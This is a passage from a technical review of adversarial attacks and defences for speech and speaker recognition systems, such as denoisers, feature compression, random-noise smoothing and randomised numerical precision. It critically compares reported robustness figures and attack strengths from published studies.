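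Image research had already shown this weakness. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, noticed that small remnants of adversarial noise grow as they pass through a classifier. They trained their denoiser to make the classifier respond to a cleaned image as it would to the unattacked original, and won a competition for defences. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, then ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together and reduced accuracy to 0%, with a smaller perturbation budget than the original tests had used. Liao, Liang and colleagues had trained on attacks computed in advance, so training the denoiser through the classifier's loss was not enough without new attacks generated during training.

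Speech denoisers are vulnerable too. Sreeram, Mehlman and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual-based deep-learning denoiser as a defense against adversarial attacks on ASR systems*, fine-tuned the Demucs denoiser and put it in front of an unchanged DeepSpeech. They tested it against Kenansville, an attack that removes faint components of the speech and uses no gradients, so the test couldn't show whether the defense is weak against attacks that compute gradients through the denoiser.

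Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues later attacked Demucs and three other denoisers directly in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), and made all four produce unintelligible speech. The noise was generally imperceptible in a listening study that covered three of the denoisers. Exploding gradients, a form of gradient masking, gave the fourth some protection. Noise computed on one denoiser didn't work on another, so an attacker needs the target denoiser's gradients.

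Schwarzer and colleagues also tried attacks that aimed to worsen the scores of other neural networks, including Whisper, when run on the denoiser's output. These attacks made the denoiser produce adversarial noise against the second network. The researchers didn't want this, because their goal was speech that people couldn't understand, but it is what an attacker needs when a recogniser transcribes the denoiser's output.

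An attacker can make a denoiser replace the speaker's words. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, pushed a conventional denoiser's output towards a different recorded sentence. With the attack noise about 13 dB quieter than the input, Whisper's transcript of the output had a WER of 20% against the attacker's sentence. A diffusion denoiser with random sampling resisted the attack better, with a WER of 80% at the same settings.

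### Attacking the recogniser alone, or the front end as well

Joshi and colleagues computed all their test attacks through the whole defended system. That was the right choice for measuring robustness, but it doesn't show how good each defence would have looked against an unaware attacker. An earlier experiment from the same group helps here. Żelasko and colleagues put a vocoder in front of DeepSpeech 2. The vocoder is a generative network that rebuilds the waveform from its spectrogram, in the hope of losing the adversarial noise on the way. They had trained this version of the recogniser on speech with added random noise. The table gives WER against the correct transcript:

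| Attack | No vocoder | Vocoder, attack on recogniser alone | Vocoder, attack through both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 17.0% | 17.5% |
| FGSM, $\epsilon$ = 0.01 | 69.5% | 34.0% | 47.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps, $\epsilon$ = 0.001 | 30.1% | 31.4% | 44.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, $\epsilon$ = 0.01 | 87.5% | 32.1% | 76.7% |
| Longer targeted attack | 97.2% | 37.2% | 97.6% |

At $\epsilon$ = 0.01, the vocoder seemed to reduce WER under PGD by 55 points, but the reduction was only 11 points when an adaptive attack was optimised through the vocoder as well. At $\epsilon$ = 0.001, the adaptive attack caused a higher WER with the vocoder than PGD did without it, so the defence had given the attacker another network to exploit.

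Żelasko and colleagues still considered the vocoder useful because the longer attack failed to produce the attacker's sentence even when it went through both networks, with a WER of 93.0% against that sentence. But the same attack had also failed on this recogniser without the vocoder, with a WER of 82.6%. The attack ran for at most 125 steps, with settings tuned on the original DeepSpeech 2, so much of the apparent protection could come from the noise training or from stopping the attack too soon.

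Shao and colleagues saw a similar reversal with a defence that cuts the recording into short chunks before recognition. On a second conformer, trained with CTC, 0.16-second chunks raised the WER against the attacker's sentence from 19.0% to 61.1% when the attacker had used the whole recording. When the attacker used chunks of the same length, the WER fell to 20.4%.

### What joint training achieved

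The denoiser trained on stored attacks failed under adaptive attack. Joshi and colleagues summarise the joint systems by their average change from the undefended recogniser, in percentage points of WER:

| Attack | Joint system | Against the correct transcript | Against the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Both parts updated | −19.3 | – |
| PGD, 7 steps | Recogniser frozen | −22.3 | – |
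| PGD, 500 steps | Recogniser frozen | −45.08 | +68.05 |

The abstracts of the published paper and of the preprint, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (2022), call the 22.3-point change an increase, but the results table shows a decrease.

The 500-step result is the most impressive. A WER near 100% against the attacker's sentence means that the recogniser transcribed almost none of it, so a rise of 68 points implies that the attack often worked on the undefended recogniser and rarely on the defended one. The frozen version was the best defence under both PGD attacks, so it also beat adversarial fine-tuning of the recogniser alone. The extra layers may have helped by giving the system more capacity to remove noise before the recogniser amplified it.

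But an average over several budgets can hide large differences between them. In Żelasko and colleagues' experiment, the noise-trained DeepSpeech 2 with its vocoder averaged 63.1% WER under FGSM attacks that ignored the vocoder, compared with 65.4% for the original recogniser. That 2-point improvement combines a 44-point gain at $\epsilon$ = 0.01 with losses of 11 to 15 points at the smallest and the two largest budgets. An average gain of 19.3 points could likewise come mostly from one budget, possibly one where the noise is loud enough to bother a listener.

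It is also odd that freezing the recogniser gave the best protection against PGD, since a system with both parts trainable should be able to learn anything the frozen version can. Perhaps updating all the weights on a small amount of fine-tuning data led to overfitting, or perhaps having more trainable weights made it easier to resist the particular attack used in training.

### How strong the attacks were

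PGD with seven steps is a weak attack, but 500 steps is respectable for 2022. Shao and colleagues followed the advice of the evaluation team for GARD, a US defence research programme on AI robustness. The team had found that results under PGD with many steps were a good indication of robustness to other attacks.

An attack's strength depends on its step size as well as its number of steps. Shao and colleagues used steps of $1.5\epsilon/I$ for an attack of $I$ steps, so each audio sample could move at most 1.5 times the cap in total. If its gradient kept changing sign, it ended up close to where it started. In their example sentence at $\epsilon$ = 0.1, seven steps gave noise at an SNR of 2.9 dB and 500 steps gave 19.8 dB. The 17 dB difference is a factor of seven in amplitude, so the longer attack used at most a seventh of the amplitude it was allowed. Larger steps might have done more damage.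 Joshi and colleagues set their step size by a different rule, so this calculation doesn't apply to their attack.

Joshi and colleagues used only targeted attacks, which makes the WER they measured against the correct transcript hard to interpret. A targeted attack tries to produce the attacker's sentence, so any damage to the correct transcript is a by-product, and a failed attack may leave many of the speaker's words intact. An untargeted attack with the same budget could raise the WER further. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the defence keeps the attacker's sentence out of the transcript than that it keeps the transcript correct.

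The defended systems also added random noise to the audio, with a standard deviation of 0.001, so attacks on them should use EOT. Joshi and colleagues report neither EOT nor random restarts. Żelasko and colleagues found that noise of this size had little effect on their recognisers, so averaging over it might not have changed much, especially for the 500-step attack. The undefended recogniser had no added noise, so repeating the attacks on the defended systems without it would show how much of the improvement came from the noise.

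The test set had 100 utterances, a common size when attacks are this slow. Shao and colleagues also report using 100 utterances, but all their WERs are whole multiples of 1/225 or 1/216. That suggests a test of about 225 words, whereas 100 LibriSpeech utterances usually contain around 2,000. Their figures for the undefended recogniser, such as a WER of 4.9% on clean speech and 61.3% under seven-step PGD at $\epsilon$ = 0.01, may therefore come from about ten sentences.

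### Later tests of denoisers

Nobody appears to have retested the joint design with a stronger attack or a newer recogniser. Nafez and colleagues (2026) cite it, but the denoisers they tested were not trained together with the recogniser. They put CleanUNet, a standard speech denoiser, and the diffusion purifier from Kühne and colleagues in front of Whisper-medium. The attack noise was computed on the public version of Whisper, without accounting for the denoisers.

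| Defence of Whisper-medium | Polish, clean | Polish, attacked | Portuguese, clean | Portuguese, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 12.9% | 44.0% | 16.1% | 42.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and CleanUNet | 10.9% | 64.2% | 14.2% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and diffusion purifier | 23.1% | 51.8% | 29.4% | 54.4% |

CleanUNet did little harm to clean speech but left almost two thirds of the words wrong under attack. Adversarial fine-tuning without a denoiser did about 20 percentage points better. This is weak evidence about Joshi and colleagues' design, because CleanUNet was trained to remove ordinary background noise and its training included no adversarial examples.

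A fair retest would train a denoiser in front of a frozen Whisper, using newly generated attacks, and compare it with adversarial fine-tuning of Whisper. Both methods should get the same training time, because each attack step on the denoiser and Whisper together passes through two networks and so takes longer. If the joint system were still more robust under a long untargeted attack, an organisation could protect a large public recogniser by training only the much smaller denoiser.

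## Speaker recognition: adversarial training combined with a random transformation

Speaker recognition identifies who is talking, not what they say. It is relevant to speech-to-text because it provides the most thorough test of adversarial training combined with a random transformation. Joshi and colleagues also added random noise to the audio in their jointly trained recognisers, but they reported no attack that averaged over the noise. Chen and colleagues used averaging attacks in their 2022 study of speaker recognition, and varied the attack enough to show how much the result depends on it.

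*Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) had found that PGD training was the best of several defences for a speaker recogniser, but that it was not effective against noise with an L2 limit. Chen and colleagues asked whether also transforming the input would help.

The experiments used two speaker recognition systems. ivector-PLDA, an older statistical model, chose among ten speakers and correctly identified 99.8% of 1,000 clean recordings. AudioNet, a convolutional network trained to tell apart 251 speakers, correctly identified 99.1% of 2,887 clean recordings. Only AudioNet could be adversarially trained, because ivector-PLDA learns without labels. All the attacks were untargeted, and most could change each audio sample by at most 0.002.

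The 22 transformations included rounding, random noise, smoothing, frequency filters and seven audio codecs. The other eight were versions of feature compression (FeCo), the paper's own method.

### How FeCo works

A speaker recogniser first converts a recording into frames, each a short list of numbers describing the sound at one moment. FeCo groups similar frames and replaces each group with its average. The version that did best cuts the number of frames to a fifth, so a one-second clip goes from 100 frames to 20.

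The grouping method is k-means. It picks 20 frames at random as starting centres, assigns every frame to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps. The result depends on the starting centres, and there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 frames from 100, though many lead to the same groups.

Random starting centres can change the sign of a gradient. For example, k-means might compress three frames with one number each, 0, 4 and 9, to two. Starting from 0 and 4, it groups them as {0} and {4, 9} and outputs 0 and 6.5. Starting from 4 and 9, it groups them as {0, 4} and {9} and outputs 2 and 9. The middle frame affects the second output in the first run and the first output in the second run. If the network's loss rises with the second output and falls with the first, the gradient for that frame is positive in the first run and negative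 in the second. Each gradient is correct for its own run, but the defender will draw new starting centres when the attacker submits the recording.

Backpropagation also holds the groups fixed, so the gradient does not account for the way a small change to the audio can move a frame into a different group.

The order of the averages is also random, because it follows the order of the starting centres. A speaker recogniser can still work with shuffled frames, since a voice sounds much the same throughout a recording, but a speech recogniser would lose the order of the words. Chen and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the frames in order, which would suit speech-to-text. On the ten-speaker system, under ten steps of PGD that did not account for the defence, this version scored 3.9%, against 16.3% for the shuffling version. It also compressed less, to about one frame in three, so the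 shuffling may not explain the whole difference.

### Matching the attack to the defence

Chen and colleagues backpropagated directly through the smoothing and filtering transformations. They used BPDA for rounding and the codecs, and EOT for random noise and FeCo.

BPDA worked against rounding and against variable-bit-rate MP3 and AAC, which barely change the audio. Constant-bit-rate codecs such as Opus and Speex alter the waveform much more, so the substitute gradient was poor and accuracy didn't fall. *SEC4SR* (2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that some transformations became more effective under adaptive attack. But an attacker who knows about a defence can always ignore it, so a higher score under adaptive attack means the adaptation failed. Chen and colleagues left the codecs out of their adversarial training experiments because they had no usable gradient.

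They also designed an attack specifically for FeCo. It repeats every frame of an adversarial recording about five times so that FeCo would merge the copies and restore the original frames. FeCo restored almost the same frames, but in a different order. When they fed the repeated frames directly into the system, without turning them back into sound, the attack reduced accuracy to 7.9% with ten steps of PGD. EOT was more effective and produced less noticeable noise.

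Two other attacks needed no gradients from the model. SirenAttack moves a group of candidate noises towards whichever ones have worked best so far. FAKEBOB estimates a gradient by adding random noise $u_i$, scaled by a small $\sigma$, to $m$ copies of the recording and comparing the losses:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(x+\sigma u_i)\,u_i$$

A random defence also changes these losses from one copy to the next, which makes the estimate unreliable. Chen and colleagues raised $m$ from 50 to 300 for the adversarially trained models, but the model with FeCo still scored 98.1% against FAKEBOB. This score is weak evidence of how that model would do against an attacker with access to gradients.

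### Accuracy before and after tuning the attack

For the combined defence, Chen and colleagues put the transformation inside AudioNet and adversarially trained the whole network with ten-step PGD. When the transformation was random, the training attack averaged over ten draws of it at each step.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Attacks on adversarially trained models with random transformations used 50 draws per step, except in the last column, where Chen and colleagues tuned the attack on 1,000 of the recordings.

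| Defence | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Tuned PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeCo alone, ten speakers, attack ignores FeCo | 94.0 | 16.3 | 20.8 | – |
| Adversarial training alone | 95.7 | 58.2 | 53.8 | 47.0 |
| Adversarial training and rounding | 95.7 | 72.1 | 64.1 | – |
| Adversarial training and random noise | 95.6 | 61.1 | 59.2 | – |
| Adversarial training and FeCo | 97.8 | 93.7 | 85.5 | 60.6 |

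The first row comes from the other speaker system. There is no result for AudioNet with FeCo and ordinary training, so these scores can't show how well FeCo would work there on its own.

Before tuning, FeCo seemed to add 32 percentage points to adversarial training under 100 steps of PGD. After tuning, the gain was 14 points. Most of the drop came from a better-tuned attack on the FeCo model, which used 275 draws per step instead of 50 and a step size of $\epsilon/20$ instead of $\epsilon/5$. The first attack was already adaptive and already used EOT, but the FeCo model's accuracy measured with it was 25 points too high.

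The comparison with random noise changes even more. The noise-defended model's accuracy stopped falling at about 50 draws, so the original attack was strong enough for noise but far too weak for FeCo. FeCo's lead shrinks from 26 points to about one when its accuracy under the tuned attack is compared with the noise-defended model's accuracy under the untuned attack. This comparison slightly favours noise, because smaller steps might have lowered its score too, but it leaves little evidence that FeCo's elaborate clustering protects much better than adding noise.

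Adding a transformation to adversarial training didn't always help. Under 100-step PGD, two kinds of smoothing and a reduced sampling rate each lowered accuracy to between 43% and 44%, about 10 points below adversarial training alone. Rounding appeared to add 10 points, bringing accuracy to 64%, but under FAKEBOB the model with rounding was less accurate than the one without it (80% compared with 86%). The BPDA gradient may therefore have been misleading on the model with rounding, and the 64% could be too high.

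The combined defence got its most impressive score against an L2 attack, which searches for the quietest noise that fools the model by a chosen margin, with no fixed cap on the noise. At a margin of 1, the attack fooled adversarial training alone every time, at an average SNR of 37 dB, but left the FeCo model with 96% accuracy at 30 dB. The small margin probably explains much of this, because noise that only just fools the model under one set of random draws can easily fail under the next. When Chen and colleagues raised the margin to 25, the attack succeeded almost every time, at 15.6 dB. That noise had about 100 times the amplitude of the noise used against the undefended model, at 55.9 dB, and about 12 times the amplitude of the noise used against adversarial training alone, so FeCo did make this attack much more audible. Chen and colleagues describe the SNR as three times smaller than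 for the undefended model, which understates the difference because decibels are logarithmic. A search with more than 50 draws might have found quieter noise.

### Checking the two headline figures

Chen and colleagues report in their abstract that the combination increases accuracy by 13.62% and attack cost by two orders of magnitude. The accuracy gain is in percentage points, from 47.0% to 60.62%, so the error rate under attack fell by about a quarter, from 53% to 39%. Each score is based on 1,000 recordings and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the gain is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of recordings. But each score seems to come from a single trained model, and a second training run could give a somewhat different gap.

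The factor of 275 is the ratio of 27,500 gradients to 100, the points at which the two attacks stopped improving. But the attacks did different amounts of harm, and an attacker would care more about how many gradients it takes to reach the same accuracy. Ten gradients lowered accuracy to 58% with adversarial training alone, while the attack on the combination needed 27,500 to lower it to 61%. By that measure, the number of gradients needed rose by a factor of more than 2,000.

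But 27,500 is only the lowest count among the successful attacks that Chen and colleagues found, and another attack may need fewer. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) attacked five image defences that earlier researchers had broken with averaged gradients. They switched off the averaging and took more or smaller steps where needed. The attacks still succeeded at least 96% of the time, and none used more gradients than the original. For the defence that randomly resized and padded images, the attack used 200 gradients instead of 30,000.

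The same shortcut might work on FeCo. Chen and colleagues gained almost nothing from running beyond 100 steps, but they tested this only with steps of $\epsilon/5$, which are too large for averaging across steps to work well. Suppose a single draw gives the right sign for one audio sample 54% of the time. The noise on that sample then follows a random walk between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and in the long run each position is about 1.17 times (0.54/0.46) as likely as the next one down. Steps of $\epsilon/5$ allow only 11 positions, so the noise averages about 30% of its best value however long the attack runs. Reducing the steps to $\epsilon/100$ allows 201 positions and raises the long-run average to about 94%.

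The smaller steps need many gradients, though, because the noise advances only 0.08 of a step per gradient on average. It takes roughly 1,200 gradients to get close to the edge. After 100, it has covered only 8% of the distance, so the attack looks weak. In this simple model, the long single-draw attack would still need less than a twentieth of the 27,500 gradients. Real gradients change as the noise changes, and FeCo's may be less than 54% reliable, so the saving could be smaller.

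Even if an attack really needs 275 times as much computation, the protection is limited, because a one-second attack would still take less than five minutes. The 275 gradients within a step also don't depend on each other, so an attacker with enough hardware can compute them in parallel. The extra computation matters more to someone who wants to alter thousands of recordings, including a researcher testing the defence. Chen and colleagues tuned their attack on about a third of the test set because using all of it would have taken too much effort.

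### Fewer errors or a harder search?

The 14-point gain has three possible explanations. The network may make fewer errors within the perturbation budget, the attack may have missed errors that exist, or the attacker may be hindered by not knowing which random transformation the defender will draw next. More computation can help the attacker find missed errors but not predict the next draw.

Chen and colleagues favour the first explanation, arguing that FeCo gives the network a slightly different version of each recording every time, so it learns from more varied data. The rise in clean accuracy from 95.7% to 97.8% supports this. But the training attack on the FeCo model computed ten times as many gradients as the attack in plain adversarial training, so the comparison didn't hold training effort constant.

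The hidden draw could also matter a great deal. In tests on image purifiers, *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* compared the EOT gradient with the gradient for the random draw the defender then used. Their average correlation was only 0.17, so the EOT noise may have been far from the best noise for that draw.

A random transformation protects less against an attacker who can retry, because the attack only has to succeed on one draw. The defender can make this much less likely by averaging the network's output over many draws before deciding. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that researchers should count an attack on a random defence as successful only if it defeats this averaged decision, with enough draws to make the decision stable. However, averaging multiplies the computation the defender needs and gives the attacker a nearly fixed function to attack.

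Gao and colleagues argue that a random transformation protects a model only as long as the model responds differently to different draws. Training on transformed data makes the model more consistent, and so does voting over several draws, and both reduce the protection. They prove this for a simple case. Each input is a single number, normally distributed around +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classifier looks at its sign. The defence adds random noise that has a mean of 1. For an attacker who can shift the input by 0.5, and noise with a standard deviation of 1, their formulas give these results:

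| Classifier | Correct on clean inputs | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random noise, not retrained | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random noise, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where noise helps a little. But the noise also causes mistakes on clean inputs, and the classifier gets fewer answers right under attack than it would with no defence. AudioNet with FeCo became more accurate both on clean recordings and under attack, so this mechanism can't be the main reason for its gain. The gain could still come from better training, the averaging of similar frames or an incomplete search.

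One experiment would distinguish between most of these explanations. Researchers could fix FeCo's starting centres, tell the attacker what they are, and run ordinary PGD with small steps. The gradients would be the same on every run, so one draw per step would be enough. If accuracy stayed near 61%, the network would really be making fewer errors. If it fell to 47%, the gain would depend on randomness. Continuing the EOT attack with more and smaller steps would then show whether the attacker lacked computing time or knowledge of the draw. A further fall in accuracy would point to computing time.

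Another useful control would be to train one network with random FeCo and another with fixed centres, then test both with fixed centres under the same attack. If the first did better, that would support Chen and colleagues' explanation about varied training data.

Some random defences cause no such difficulty for the attacker. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that EOT was no stronger than plain PGD against an image classifier that uses randomness at test time. The classifier's accuracy also held steady under 1,000 attack steps and ten restarts.

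Nobody appears to have published a later attack on the combined defence. Bai and colleagues' 2026 work on speaker verification focuses on purifiers, partly because adversarial training requires retraining every protected model. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, excludes randomised models. According to its documentation, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, defences outside its rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. A new test of FeCo should be fairly easy to set up, since Chen and colleagues released their code and adversarial recordings through SpeakerGuard. SpeakerGuard's example attack on FeCo uses 50 draws, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to raise that number first.

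## Recognisers defended by random noise or compression

A defender without the resources for adversarial training can alter each recording just before the recogniser transcribes it. Adding random noise may mask the attacker's changes, and compressing the audio with a codec may remove them. Neither method requires training on adversarial examples, and some versions require no training. But both interfere with the gradients an attack uses, so their measured robustness depends heavily on how the attacker computes those gradients.

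### Adding noise and voting on the words

Randomised smoothing, which gave Wu and colleagues' digit classifier its guaranteed accuracy, runs a model on many noisy copies of a recording and takes the most common output. Olivier and Raj adapted it to speech recognition in 2021, but a hundred noisy copies of a sentence typically gave a hundred different transcripts, so the most common one was almost meaningless.

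They voted on words instead, using ROVER, a 1997 program that combines the outputs of several recognisers. ROVER lines up the transcripts and picks the most frequent word at each position. If three noisy copies give "turn the light off", "burn the lights off" and "turn the lights of", every transcript is wrong but the vote gives "turn the lights off". They used only 16 copies because ROVER's running time grows faster than the number of transcripts.

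At a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.02, the added noise was only 7 to 11 dB quieter than the speech in most recordings, and it raised DeepSpeech 2's WER on unattacked speech from 9.7% to 63%. Fine-tuning for one epoch on speech with the same kind of noise lowered this to 16%, and voting lowered it further to 12%. For owners who can't retrain their recogniser, Olivier and Raj offered a speech enhancement filter that removes some of the noise. With the filter and voting, WER was 26%.

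Their untargeted attack was PGD with 50 steps and 16 EOT draws per step, using BPDA for the filter. The table gives WER on 100 utterances, capped at 100%. Every defence that uses noise has $\sigma$ = 0.02. The last column gives the SNR that Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack needed to get all or most of its target sentence transcribed, so lower is better for the defender.

| Defence of DeepSpeech 2 | Clean | PGD, 35 dB | PGD, 30 dB | PGD, 25 dB | PGD, 20 dB | Targeted attack |
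|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 63% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 59% | 71% | 79% | 100% | 16 dB |
| Noise in training only | 13% | 46% | 63% | 83% | 100% | 15 dB |
| Noise at recognition only | 72% | 79% | 82% | 87% | 96% | 10 dB |
| Noise in both | 19% | 35% | 46% | 64% | 77% | 8 dB |
| Noise in both, and voting | 14% | 34% | 46% | 60% | 77% | 8 dB |
| Noise at recognition, filter and voting | 36% | 40% | 46% | 56% | 71% | 5 dB |

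For the defence with voting and noise in both training and inference, PGD without EOT raised the WER to only 29%, 39%, 54% and 66% at the four budgets. Averaging gradients over 16 noise draws added 5 to 11 points. Olivier and Raj take this as a sign that their final figures reflect real robustness, not masked gradients. The comparison shows that plain PGD was too weak, but not that 16 draws were enough. The accuracy of Chen and colleagues' noise-defended speaker model levelled off only at about 50 draws. The EOT attack also computed 800 gradients per recording instead of 50, so the extra computation may explain part of the gap.

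More than half of the protection came from training on noise. A network trained on noise but given none at recognition time is deterministic, so it has no random gradients to confuse an attacker. Even so, this training cut WER at 35 dB from 63% to 46%, and the targeted attack needed noise 12 dB louder. Adding noise at recognition time lowered WER by another 11 points and raised the noise the attack needed by another 7 dB. Voting made almost no difference under attack, though it recovered some of the accuracy on clean speech.

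With added noise and no retraining, the recogniser gets 72% of the words wrong even before an attack. An attack at 35 dB raises its WER by only 7 points, but this is weak evidence of robustness because few correct words were left to change. The filter's results at 20 and 25 dB are also hard to trust. The filter does better than the retrained recogniser under these attacks, despite making many more errors on clean speech. BPDA would produce the same pattern if its stand-in for the filter were inaccurate, because the attack would then be weaker.

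Olivier and Raj describe their strongest defence as robust to all attacks with inaudible noise. The evidence fits this claim for targeted attacks, because noise at 8 dB is plainly audible. But an untargeted attack with nearly inaudible noise, at 35 dB, still raised WER from 14% to 34%.

### Why random noise doesn't drown the attack

An attack at 35 dB is much smaller than the random noise the defender adds. For speech with an RMS level of 0.05, the attack changes each audio sample by at most 0.0009, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, more than 20 times as much.

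It survives because its small changes all work together. Over a ten-second recording of 160,000 samples, the attack has an L2 norm of

$$0.0009 \times \sqrt{160{,}000} \approx 0.36$$

The random noise has a norm of about 8, much larger than the attack's, but it spreads over 160,000 independent directions. Along the attacker's direction, its standard deviation $\sigma$ is only 0.02, so the attack's norm is 18 times $\sigma$. The argument for randomised smoothing instead assumes that $\sigma$ is much larger than the attack's norm.

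The same calculation limits what can be proved. Olivier and Raj extended the smoothing theorem from labels to transcripts. Suppose that, with random noise added, the recogniser's transcript has a WER below $k$ against some sentence $s$ with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half. Then this remains more likely than not after any change to the recording with an L2 norm below

$$R = \tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(1-p)\big) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

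With $\sigma$ = 0.02 and $p$ = 99%, the guaranteed radius $R$ is about 0.047. For the ten-second recording, that corresponds to an SNR of 53 dB, or a change of about 0.0001 per sample. In Prescott and colleagues' baseline, PGD limited to that change barely harmed even an undefended Whisper. Verifying the guarantee would also take tens of thousands of runs per sentence, which Olivier and Raj considered infeasible for a large recogniser. The evidence that the defence is robust at 35 dB therefore depends entirely on how strong their attack was.

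### Does training on ordinary noise help?

A short expansion suggests why training on random noise gives some protection against adversarial noise. Let $\eta$ be random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each sample. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the first-order effects on the loss cancel and leave

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[L(x+\eta)\big] \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}$$

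Training on noise thus penalises the curvature of the loss. If the loss is based on log-probabilities and the network's probabilities are accurate, the average curvature equals the average squared gradient. Noise training therefore also shrinks the input gradients, though less directly than adversarial training does. The approximation is rough for noise as loud as Olivier and Raj's.

Everyday noise matches an attack less directly than white noise does. In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) trained four types of recogniser on 100 hours of LibriSpeech. They trained three versions of each, one without augmentation, one with the speed varied by 5% either way, and one with speed changes, background noise and echo together. They then ran Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack on 300 recordings per model, with up to 3,000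 steps.

The SNRs in the table are segmental (averaged over short frames), so they aren't comparable with Olivier and Raj's. "All" means all three kinds of augmentation.

| Recogniser | WER on noisy speech, none → all | Attack success, none → all | Attack SNR, none | Attack SNR, speed only | Attack SNR, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 5.4% → 5.1% | 100% → 100% | 18.5 dB | 14.1 dB | 18.3 dB |
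| Encoder-decoder, 5,000 word pieces | 19.5% → 11.5% | 88% → 74% | 9.3 dB | 9.5 dB | 6.7 dB |
| Encoder-decoder, 1,000 word pieces | 21.1% → 14.4% | 98% → 96% | 19.4 dB | 18.8 dB | 15.9 dB |
| Transformer | 19.9% → 18.9% | 100% → 100% | 28.9 dB | 27.2 dB | 27.6 dB |

Full augmentation improved the two encoder-decoders most on noisy speech and also made them harder to attack. The attacker needed noise about 3 dB louder, or roughly 1.4 times the amplitude. The other two designs changed little in either respect.

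For wav2vec 2.0, speed changes alone forced the attacker to use noise 4.5 dB louder, the largest effect in the table. Oddly, adding background noise and echo to the same speed changes removed this effect. If each figure comes from a single trained model, differences of a few decibels could reflect variation between training runs. Pizzi and colleagues recommend noise augmentation as standard practice, which seems sensible because it helps with noisy speech and did no serious harm. But it is a weak defence, because the attack still succeeded at least 96% of the time on three of the four designs.

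They hoped that training with ordinary noise could avoid the computation that adversarial training requires. But neither they nor Olivier and Raj included an adversarially trained model, so these results don't show how much robustness is lost by training with noise instead.

### Changing the numerical precision at random

Pizarro, Narasimhan and Fischer (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, randomised the precision of the recogniser's arithmetic and left the audio unchanged. Graphics cards can compute with 32-bit numbers (FP32) or with either of two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, which round more coarsely. PVP picks one of the three formats at random for each recording. It needs no retraining and usually had no noticeable effect on accuracy on clean speech. Whisper's WER stayed at about 2.0% in every format, but the WER of one encoder-decoder trained in FP16 rose from 2.9% to 5.8%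 in BF16.

Pizarro and colleagues' first attacks were made without accounting for the defence. They ran 4,000 steps of the targeted attack on 100 recordings, using a single format, and then transcribed the results in all three formats. The table shows how often the transcript matched the attacker's sentence exactly when both the attack and the models' training used FP32.

| Recogniser | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 | Random format | WER against the attacker's sentence, random format |
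|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, CTC | 100% | 72% | 17% | 61% | 10.9% |
| Encoder-decoder | 100% | 52% | 23% | 59% | 18.5% |
| Transformer | 100% | 65% | 43% | 69% | 23.9% |
| Whisper | 100% | 28% | 39% | 56% | 47.3% |

Rounding probably disrupts these attacks because Carlini and Wagner's method reduces the adversarial noise until it is barely enough to change the transcription, so a tiny change in the calculation can restore an original word.

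Even so, an attacker who didn't know about PVP still got the exact sentence more than half the time. One draw in three matches the attacker's format, so the success rate can't fall much below a third, however fragile the attack is. An attacker who can submit a recording five times has an 87% chance of matching the format at least once. On the CTC model, about nine in ten of the attacker's words still appeared (last column), so many of the failed attacks missed by only a word or two. Pizarro and colleagues didn't measure how many of the speaker's own words PVP recovered.

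They then tested an attacker who knows about the defence. With three equally likely formats, the attacker doesn't need to estimate an average from random draws and can compute it exactly:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\| + \frac{c}{3}\sum_{p \,\in\, \{\text{FP32},\,\text{FP16},\,\text{BF16}\}} L\big(f_p(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

Here $f_p$ is the recogniser running in format $p$, and $c$ sets the balance between keeping the noise quiet and making the attack succeed. This is EOT with three passes per step, and it produced the attacker's sentence on all 100 recordings. The attack has no fixed noise limit, so the success rate alone can't be used to tell whether having to work in all three formats made the noise louder.

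The same attack defeated PVP as a detector. The detector transcribes a recording in each format and flags it if the transcripts differ too much, so it misses an attack that works in all formats. Against attacks that weren't designed to evade it, the detector ranked an attacked recording as more suspicious than a clean one between 75% and 98% of the time, depending on the recogniser. DistriBlock, the 2023 detector, did better on ten of the twelve models, though it needs the recogniser's output probabilities as well as the transcript.

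A later version of the paper combines the precision check with other detection features. An adaptive attack could still get past the combination, but only with perceptible noise. Pizarro and colleagues mention the computation that adversarial training requires as a reason to look for alternatives, but they don't compare PVP with adversarial training experimentally.

### Neural codecs

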